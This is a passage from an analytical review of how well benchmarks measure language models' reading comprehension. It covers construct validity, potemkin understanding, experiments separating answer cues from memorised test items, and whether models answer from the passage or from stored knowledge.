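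| Surface structure | The content of a sentence | Who climbed out of the castle? | The princess |
| Textbase | Links between sentences | Where did the princess wander after escaping? | The forest |
| Situation model | A coherent picture of the whole situation | What would happen if her mother was not sleeping? | The princess would be caught soon |

Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could answer the second question just by looking for a place. So a question can seem to require a level of comprehension that a cue makes unnecessary. They conclude that the third level is difficult to assess with most existing tests.

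Sugawara and colleagues also apply the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of construct validity. The questions should cover the relevant skills (content), and correct answers should come from the intended process (substantive). The scoring should match the parts of the ability (structural), and the results should hold up in other settings (generalizability). Scores should relate as expected to scores on other tests (external). Designers should also consider what happens when people rely on the results, including the effects of social bias (consequential). Sugawara and colleagues give priority to the substantive aspect, and tests that score the reading process are one way to address it.

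Their approach also helps with the dispute over which correlations are spurious. They call a pattern a bias if it holds only within a dataset, common sense if it holds in everyday experience, and factual knowledge if it holds in the real world without exception. So whether stored knowledge of Tambora spoils a test depends on what the test's designers want to measure.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

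Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often designers make this clear. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened them down to 522. From those, 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

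Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3% of cases, all the test items came from datasets that were simply easy to obtain, and in another 27.0%, some did.

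These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample excludes SQuAD, RACE and BoolQ because they were published too early or at conferences that the review didn't cover for that year, so the review describes the field's habits without assessing those tests.

Two of its eight recommendations are particularly relevant to reading. Designers should measure the parts of an ability separately, and they should control for anything else a task requires. Bean and colleagues suggest testing any necessary world knowledge directly and adjusting the score for it. For the yes/no question about Tambora, that would mean checking whether the model knows that New England is in North America, so that a model lacking this fact wouldn't lose marks for reading.

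### Arguments, networks and factors

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write the inference as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the set of scores for models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. A modest conclusion is that a model would score about the same on new questions from the same source. This follows from the scores if the test questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. A conclusion about comprehension needs further assumptions.

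The proposed method is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit. For example, a high SQuAD score might be taken to show that a system understands English prose. This assumes that word matching isn't enough to get the score, but scores fell when misleading sentences were added to the test paragraphs, which is evidence against that assumption. A narrower conclusion would be that the system can usually find an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph that has no misleading sentence in it.

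This procedure doesn't settle what comprehension is. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should define a construct, such as comprehension, before testing it. A nomological network, an idea from 1955, defines a construct by its expected relations to particular tasks and other abilities. A network for reading might predict that comprehension scores rise strongly with vocabulary scores and only weakly with arithmetic scores. If the results don't fit, either the tests or the network could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

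He rejects a third account of validity, which requires an ability to exist in the model and cause its scores. Research into models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, and one of his examples is the editing experiment that Budding relies on. The two uses are compatible, because a mechanism for the location of the Eiffel Tower could be evidence of tacit knowledge of that fact while revealing very little about an ability as broad as reasoning.

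Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the scores themselves. A latent-factor model explains many test scores by a few unobserved abilities, as psychologists do for people. Larger language models tend to do better on most tests, however, so an "ability" extracted this way often stands in for model size. That is a difficulty for nomological networks too, because reading and vocabulary scores might rise together for the same reason. Another approach uses scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but it doesn't allow for measurement error. Kearns combines the two, which in simplified form gives:

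ability = effect of size + other differences between models

score = effect of ability + measurement error

On results from a public leaderboard, this combination fitted better than the latent-factor model and predicted scores on unseen tests better than the scaling-law approach. But good prediction doesn't identify the ability behind the scores, because if several reading tests reward word matching, a factor for word matching would also predict their scores well.

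These proposals differ in whether they start from a conclusion, a theory of the ability or a pattern in the scores. Freiesleben accepts that the argument-based method and nomological networks can complement each other. The deeper disagreement is over whether an ability must exist inside the model as a cause, or whether predictable relations between scores are enough to justify calling something an ability.

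### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that a test made for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. A model might answer those questions correctly while misunderstanding haikus in a way no person would. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

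In their formal version, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation, f, marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h contains every interpretation that people might have. A keystone, S, is a minimal set of questions such that:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly must have the correct interpretation of the concept, f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that keystones are valid tests for models if the set of interpretations open to models, F_l, is the same as the set open to people, F_h.

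That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model might recognize a haiku only if it is about frogs. People don't make this mistake, but one question with a haiku about snow would expose it. A test only has to rule out the faulty interpretations that models could have. The argument therefore supports the weaker claim that a test valid for people may not be valid for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured potemkins in two ways. In the first, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce the rhyme.

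The second procedure was automatic:

1. Give a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects.
2. If it answers correctly, have it write five related questions.
3. Have it answer each one, sometimes correctly and sometimes with a deliberate slight error.
4. Ask the same model, in a separate query, whether each answer is correct, and count the judgements that don't match what it was told to write.

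For tasks where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 meant no better than chance. Undoing this changes how the results compare:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Actual share of errors or mismatches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Automatic procedure | 0.62 | 31% |

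They describe the automatic result as a lower bound because each mismatch reveals at least one mistake and the procedure misses cases where the model approves its own wrong answer. This reasoning supports the 31% figure, but it doesn't make 62% a minimum share of mistakes.

A model's mistake may also be one that a person would make. In the paper's own example, a model correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later rejected its own answer. The model was inconsistent, but people also get confused about how cousins are related.

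The first procedure has the same gap. Students can recite a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond by adding classification questions to the keystone, and report that this improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would pass all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They answer the objection that people might fail the tasks too by giving examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Those examples don't show how often people would go wrong, which we would need to know to compare them with the models.

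In Jia and Liang's distractor experiment, people lost far fewer points than the systems did. That makes it better evidence than the study by Mancoridis and colleagues that machines can fail at reading in ways people mostly don't, although Jia and Liang tested much older systems. Newer models have since replaced the ones Mancoridis and colleagues tested, too. The argument Mancoridis and colleagues make applies more naturally to reading skill than to stored facts, since they define a concept as a set of general rules and exclude single facts such as Lincoln's birth year.

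### Four points of disagreement

People can accept all of these scores and still disagree on four points:

1. **Cues.** Critics expect current models to use cues as the older systems did, while supporters of the comprehension view think success on varied and new tests makes that unlikely.
2. **The passage or a stored fact.** A model that holds a fact in its weights may still take the answer from the passage, and a correct answer doesn't reveal which it used.
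3. **Rewording.** If a new wording changes the answer, the model fails the test of coherent belief. Those who think scores understate knowledge could call the same change a failure of recall, and critics of cues could conclude that the original wording gave the answer away.
4. **Test design.** Better questions might rule out the routes that bypass comprehension. Alternatively, every test may depend on assumptions about models that its own scores can't confirm.

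## Do current models answer from cues or from memorised test items?

Without its nouns, the last sentence of the Tambora passage reads "In the of 1816, killed much of the in". The hypothesis "No crops failed in New England in 1816" becomes "No failed in in 1816". A reader can no longer tell what killed what, or what failed. If a model still labels the pair a contradiction, it may have recognised the original pair from its training data, or it may have treated "No" as a sign of contradiction.

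If models rely on memorised items, they should answer the damaged items correctly more often when the originals were in their training data. If they rely on cues, they should do better on damaged items whose hypothesis contains words that predict the label, whether or not they have seen the originals, and this advantage should disappear once those words are removed.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested both predictions on eight language models. Most of their evidence comes from NLI.

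### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used two natural language inference (NLI) tests. Crowdworkers' writing habits left cues in MultiNLI. ANLI has fewer cues because its hypotheses had to fool strong models. For comparison, the researchers included RoBERTa, an older BERT-type model trained on the task.

They measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survives the damage:

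R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c)

Here s is the score and c is the score from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% when the nouns were removed, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

Damaged text also pushes many models toward a single answer. With the nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring label, which raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%. They couldn't do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which returned no scores for the labels.

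| System | MultiNLI, intact | R without nouns | ANLI, intact | R without nouns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa (two versions) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
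| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Shuffling the words produced a sharper contrast. The four open models (Qwen, Muse Glimmer and the two OLMos) kept 32–52% on MultiNLI, but the smaller OLMo kept almost nothing on ANLI.

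Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But this result can't show whether reasoning models in general behave differently, because it comes from one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction for favouring one label.

Cues may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, because ANLI items also seem to depend more on specific details. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed only the numbers, the open models kept 96–98% on MultiNLI but 65–71% on ANLI. Numbers are rarely a cue to the label, so removing words probably takes more necessary information from ANLI than from MultiNLI.

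### Looking for the test items in training data

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation is a reasonable suspicion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for it in three ways.

Qwen3.8-27B first had to fill in one hidden word in each item. On the sentence-pair tests, it restored 43–70% of the hidden words, but this is not strong evidence of memorisation because many of those words also appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy them. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate dropped to 23–35%, and it was no higher for MultiNLI than for most of ANLI.

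The second check used the probabilities that a model assigns to the least likely tokens in an item, which should be higher if the text was in its training data. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI showed the strongest signs of having been in OLMo 3 32B's training data. But those rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on the articles and not on the test items.

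For the third check, the researchers searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word strings from the test items. They found the premises of 72% of items in ANLI's first round, 71% in its second and 21% in MultiNLI. They found only 1–4% of the hypotheses that were long enough to search for.

If exposure protected items from damage, items with premises in the training data should have been damaged less than those without. The researchers made 80 comparisons between the two groups. In seven, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, but these differences went in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four such results.

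This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it may seem. A Wikipedia sentence doesn't come with an NLI label, so memorising it doesn't give a model the answer. A better comparison would use items whose hypotheses were in the training data, but each test had only 10 to 18 of these. Another limitation is that the search used the data for OLMo 2, the previous version, and would have missed paraphrased copies. The other models' training data aren't available to search.

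### Removing the cue words

To test the prediction about cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided MultiNLI into "easy" and "hard" items using a simple hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. When the nouns were removed, scores fell less on easy items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the premise was removed, the difference was about 17 or 18 points for the OLMo models.

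They then kept only the nouns and verbs. The Tambora pair becomes "summer frost killed corn crop New England" and "crops failed New England", which looks like an entailment without the "No". In this condition, the easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones for all three models. Memorisation doesn't predict this reversal, because a model should be able to recognise a remembered item at least as well from its nouns and verbs as from the words left when its nouns are removed.

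This condition also removes adjectives and adverbs, so negation words are probably not the only cues. Putting the adjectives back raised the open models' R on MultiNLI from 30–38% to 46–55%.

The other five models didn't show the same pattern. Without nouns, GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, while Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference in any condition. These models may rely on cues that the classifier can't detect, such as words shared between the two sentences. The study also can't rule out that they memorised parts of MultiNLI.

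### 368 new items

The strongest evidence comes from items that no model could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that weren't being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles. For one style they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for the other they followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

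Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels matched. That left 168 items in MultiNLI's style, 148 "cue-free" items and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Style | Accuracy, intact | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
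|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MultiNLI | 100.0% | 72% | 49% |
| | Cue-free | 97.3% | 47% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | MultiNLI | 98.2% | 73% | 59% |
| | Cue-free | 94.6% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | MultiNLI | 98.2% | 60% | 56% |
| | Cue-free | 94.6% | 51% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MultiNLI | 99.4% | 53% | 46% |
| | Cue-free | 96.6% | 49% | 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | MultiNLI | 98.2% | 50% | not tested |
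| | Cue-free | 93.9% | 42% | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the ANLI-style items, by between 4 points (DeepSeek) and 25 points (Qwen). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the ANLI-style items. Both styles used the same pool of premises, so different source material can't explain the result, though it might explain part of the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI themselves.

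The styles also differed in other ways that could matter. The cue-free hypotheses were longer, and the MultiNLI-style ones had stronger cues than MultiNLI itself. The simple classifier correctly labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items, compared with 54.3% of the original test items and 41.9% of the cue-free items. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

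New items also can't show where the models learned the cues. A model that trained on leaked MultiNLI items could have learned the item writers' habits without memorising any answers. Contamination would then raise its scores on new items in the same style, and a search for memorised test items wouldn't detect it.

On the intact cue-free items, the eight models scored 93–98%, one to five points below their scores on the MultiNLI-style items. The models can therefore draw these fairly simple inferences without the best-known cues. A model that falls back on "No" when half the words are missing may not need to when it has the full text. The experiments with damaged text show that cues are available to current models, but not how often a model's answer to an intact item depends on one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a high MultiNLI score neither confirms nor refutes understanding,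 because models can get one with or without it.

### Word pairs in 19 benchmarks

MultiNLI could be unusually flawed. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including law, causal reasoning, moral judgement and NLI. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's body language.) For each benchmark, they trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from single words, pairs of adjacent words or measures of readability.

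They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the classifier's accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a test with two equally common answers, 60% accuracy gives κ = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and 80% gives 0.6. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on a legal task about corporate lobbying and on SpaceNLI, a test of spatial inference. These classifiers can't reason about law or space, so a system could earn many of the points on those two tests without such reasoning.

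Pacchiardi and colleagues then used results from 44 models in 11 families to test whether language models did better on the items that the classifiers had predicted correctly. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on those items, but no family's result was significant at the 0.05 level after correction for multiple comparisons (the lowest adjusted p-value was 0.059). Models in the same family also took many of the same tests, so they don't provide independent evidence.

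The predictable items may have been easier, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The newest models they tested were versions of GPT-4, so the study is better evidence about the benchmarks than about current models.

### Options without a question

Evaluators can also delete the question from a multiple-choice item and have a model choose among the options. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models can reach up to 70% accuracy this way on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a described event.

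*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models can also answer items in newer benchmarks from the options alone. Some of their success comes from shallow strategies, such as choosing the one option that differs in kind from the others. In other cases, a model infers the missing question. Given the options Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice, for example, a model might guess that the question asks for the capital of France. It would then be using the knowledge the item was meant to test.

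*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, uses this distinction. It flags an item only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and the question they reconstruct differs from the real one. This is a better criterion than accuracy alone, but it assumes that the reconstructed question influenced the choice. A model could choose the odd one out and then write a plausible question to fit.

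### Models that have the facts and don't use them

A model can follow a cue even when it has the knowledge it needs. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion weights closed-book comparison questions, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately. If a model gives the lengths in the right order but chooses the wrong river, it has the relevant facts, but its answer doesn't follow from them.

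They did this for ten kinds of quantity, including city populations, building heights and the heat of chilli peppers. Ranking the two things by a model's own numbers was consistently more accurate than its direct choice. The smallest models' choices were barely better than guessing.

Lehmann and colleagues identified three cues behind the choices: which name came first, which was more popular, and which had stronger associations with words like "longest". These cues often point to the right answer; for example, the tallest mountain is also the most famous. To separate the cues from knowledge, they selected comparisons so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model had the numbers in the right order.

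They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue favoured the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favoured the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect. For name order, the ratio was nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, so this model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and slightly lower for word associations. In most small and mid-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model had the right numbers.

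Larger models' choices matched their own numbers more often, particularly when the two values were far apart. This explains how they could outperform smaller models that had more accurate numbers. Reasoning before answering added 5 to 9 percentage points for the Qwen3 models but didn't make their choices fully consistent with their numbers. In some of the written reasoning, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

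Some of the gap in accuracy between the models' numbers and their direct choices comes from the scoring. If a reply contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the truth. The accuracy of direct choices was an average over 12 prompts, half of which asked for the smaller item, and models tended to do worse on those. But lenient scoring of the numbers can't explain why swapping two names changes a model's choice.

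These comparisons didn't include a passage, and none of the models was very large. They still clearly show that a model can answer correctly without using the relevant knowledge it holds. If a model knows the lengths of both rivers but chooses the Nile because of its position in the question, its answer is correct but isn't evidence that it knows the lengths.

### From sentence pairs to passages

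The NLI results carry over best to yes/no questions about a passage, because the wording of a question can favour one answer just as the wording of a hypothesis can. The noun-removal experiment wouldn't work on span questions, since it would often delete the answer, such as "Mount Tambora". With longer passages, a model can also find the answer in other ways, including by recalling stored facts or matching words in the passage to words in the question.

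Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested BioASQ, a passage-based benchmark, using 1,519 yes/no questions with extracts from biomedical research. They damaged the extracts and left the questions intact. Models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor, so the researchers measured how often a model gives a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing would give 50%.

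On BioASQ yes/no questions, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence, compared with 26–51% on MultiNLI with only the hypothesis. Cues in the questions are unlikely to explain the BioASQ result, because a classifier that used only the questions' words did no better on recent tests than always giving the more common answer. Removing function words didn't produce the MultiNLI reversal either. The models probably answered from stored biomedical knowledge. There were too few recent yes/no questions to check separately for memorised ones, but on questions with short factual answers, the models did about as well without evidence on recent questions as on older ones.

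Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep stored facts out of *JustLogic*, a passage-based test of logic. A model reads a paragraph of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A program fills the arguments with randomly chosen sentences, such as "dogs are capable of barking", so stored facts are of little use. But for "uncertain" items, the program picks a statement that is on the same topic but doesn't appear in the paragraph, while true and false statements usually reuse the paragraph's wording. A system might therefore identify many uncertain items by matching words, though it would still have to tell true statements from false ones.

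GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on this test, while the 18 people Chen and colleagues tested answered seven questions each and averaged 73.0%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers came from reasoning and how many from matching words.

Other tests reduce the overlap between questions and passages. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a single-word overlap of 53% in SQuAD and 46% in OneStopQA. NoLiMa reduces it much further by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text and wording the question differently. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

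Small models do poorly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. Missing facts can't explain the drop, because the longer texts require the same knowledge, though some of the errors on short texts may come from not knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. On an ordinary question-answering task in the same experiments, the model's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range of lengths. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that shared words help a model find the right sentence in a long text.

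Misleading passages also still lower models' scores. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in NoLiMa's texts and varied the material around it. Passages that a search system had chosen as relevant to the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages. This resembles Jia and Liang's distractor result, but there was no human comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more easily misled than people.

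Neither experiment directly measures how much a model relies on overlap. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured this for pairs of short texts, as a model's accuracy on items where high overlap points to the right answer minus its accuracy on items where it points to the wrong one. The same comparison on intact passages would show whether a model's answers depend on overlap or whether the model is only able to use it.

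## Does the answer come from the passage or from stored knowledge?

BiDAF and the other systems of 2017 learned question answering from SQuAD's training set, so they had few stored facts to use. Language models train on far more text, which usually includes Wikipedia, the source of the passages in SQuAD and BoolQ. They may therefore have stored many of the answers during training.

How much models rely on the passage varies between tests. On OKBench's questions about day-old news, GPT-4o could write few of the answers until it was given the article, whereas models did well on BioASQ's yes/no questions without being given any evidence.

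### Scores without the passage

The simplest check is to ask the questions without the passage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, did this before a larger experiment on benchmark passages that Wikipedia's editors had since changed. These are the percentages of questions that four OLMo models answered correctly without a passage:

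| Benchmark | OLMo 7B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMoE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | 36.4 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 |

The models seem to have stored the answers to very few questions in SQuAD 1.1 but more than half of those in SQuAD 2.0. Stored facts can't explain this difference, because SQuAD 2.0 consists of SQuAD 1.1's questions plus unanswerable ones.

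The prompt can explain the scores in the table. It instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" if a question was unanswerable, which is a natural reply when there is no passage. That reply is correct for every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and a model gives that reply to all of them and knows the answers to 5% of the rest. It will score 50% + 2.5% = 52.5%, which is close to the scores in the table.

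On SQuAD 1.1 and BoolQ, "unanswerable" is always wrong, so the same instruction may have lowered those scores. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, and always answering "yes" scores about 62% on the full benchmark. None of the four models did better than that, so their BoolQ scores aren't evidence for or against their having stored the answers. The SQuAD 1.1 scores are probably low partly because crowdworkers wrote the questions with the paragraph in front of them, and a question like "When did it erupt?" makes little sense without the paragraph.

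*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports a similar check on stronger models, with a prompt that made them guess. Its benchmark has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, including government reports and financial filings. Six leading models of the time tried the test questions without the documents and got 9.1% to 15.2% right, averaging 11.2%. The paper attributes about 3 points of that average to luck and the other 8 to contamination of the training data.

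The paper's estimate of lucky guesses looks too low. GPT-5, which had the highest score, got 34 yes/no and two-option questions right, and the paper attributes half of them to chance. But someone answering 68 such questions by coin toss would also get about 34 right by chance alone. A safer estimate of stored knowledge leaves these questions out and counts only correct names, dates and other specific facts. These answers made up 8.3% of the test for GPT-5 and 5.1% on average.

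"Contamination" is also a misleading word for most of this. For example, GPT-5 answered a question about who was Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014. A model could learn that from many public pages without having trained on the test question.

The paper then argues that when a model scores over 80% with the documents, the other 70 or so points represent "genuine comprehension". This subtraction assumes that a model recalls the same facts whether or not it has a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made six models disregard their stored answers in over 60% of cases. Memory may therefore contribute less than the score without documents suggests. It may also contribute more, because a document can help a model recall a fact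 that the question alone doesn't bring out. Some of the 70 points could also come from cues, such as words shared between the question and the document.

### Passages edited since training

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether models do better on passages that resemble their training text. For each model, they discarded the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

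1. Take a benchmark passage from Wikipedia and collect edited versions of it from the article's revision history.
2. For span questions, keep only versions that still contain the answer.
3. Use a separate program to measure how similar each version is in meaning to the article of the same title in the model's training data.
4. Group the passages into ten bands by similarity and compare the model's accuracy across the bands.

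Across eight open models with up to 13 billion weights and six benchmarks, accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% in the most similar band (0.9 to 1.0) and 12.5% in the band from 0.1 to 0.2. The decline was less steep on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and step-by-step reasoning didn't remove it.

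Doctoral students answered a sample of the same questions from four of the benchmarks. Their accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity decreased, so the edits can't have made most of the passages unanswerable.

A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The filter may explain this, because it removed the questions the model got right without a passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score zero. The low score suggests that on unfamiliar passages the model often gave the same answer it would have given without them, or declined to answer.

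The reason familiar passages helped is less clear. Models may process text more easily when it resembles their training data. A familiar passage may also help a model recall a stored fact, as in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests, where a model had to complete an extract from a Wikipedia article. The filter removes only the facts that a model can produce from the question alone, so some of the high accuracy on familiar passages could still come from memory.

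The passages also weren't assigned to bands at random, so those that editors had changed most may have been harder in ways that affect small models more than doctoral students. All eight models are weak by current standards, and repeating the experiment on today's strongest models would require access to their training data.

### Invented names

If a passage describes something that doesn't exist, a model can't have stored the facts in it. The markers that Hermann and colleagues used in place of names in news articles had a similar purpose. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, used made-up names instead. They started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three versions of each item:

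| Version | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on the supported items, and only slightly lower on the imaginary ones. The models could hardly have stored facts about the Zogloxians, so their answers to the imaginary items must have come from the passage. But a system could get those answers by copying whatever follows "fought for", so using invented names doesn't rule out reliance on cues.

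Basmov and colleagues then changed the imaginary passages so that they no longer answered the question. One became "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", and another began "If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights". The correct response was to decline to answer. Most of the models handled a plain "did not" well, but their scores dropped sharply on "might have" and "if". In 94.6% of its errors on the changed passages, ChatGPT answered as if the passage were a plain statement, as a system that only matched words would.

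These models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from their error rates. The design is still useful because models have no stored facts about the invented names, and the changed verbs make word matching less effective.

### Commissioned fiction

A one-sentence passage is much easier than a normal document. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had a company hire writers to produce 17,954 documents, each about 1,000 words long, on invented people, places and events. One describes a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University". Other workers wrote five questions for each document after seeing only an automatic summary, and another group looked for the answers in the full text. About a fifth of the questions had no answer there, and the benchmark includes them as unanswerable items.

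Monteiro and colleagues divided the material into five parts and planned to release them between June 2024 and June 2025, so that some of it would stay new. That schedule has ended, so newer models may have trained on all five parts.

The researchers tested 18 models on the first part of RepLiQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with Wikipedia documents. They measured recall, one of the two components of F1. Every model scored higher on TriviaQA, and Cohere's Command R+ had about half as much recall on RepLiQA as on TriviaQA. The researchers take this as a sign that the models relied on memory.

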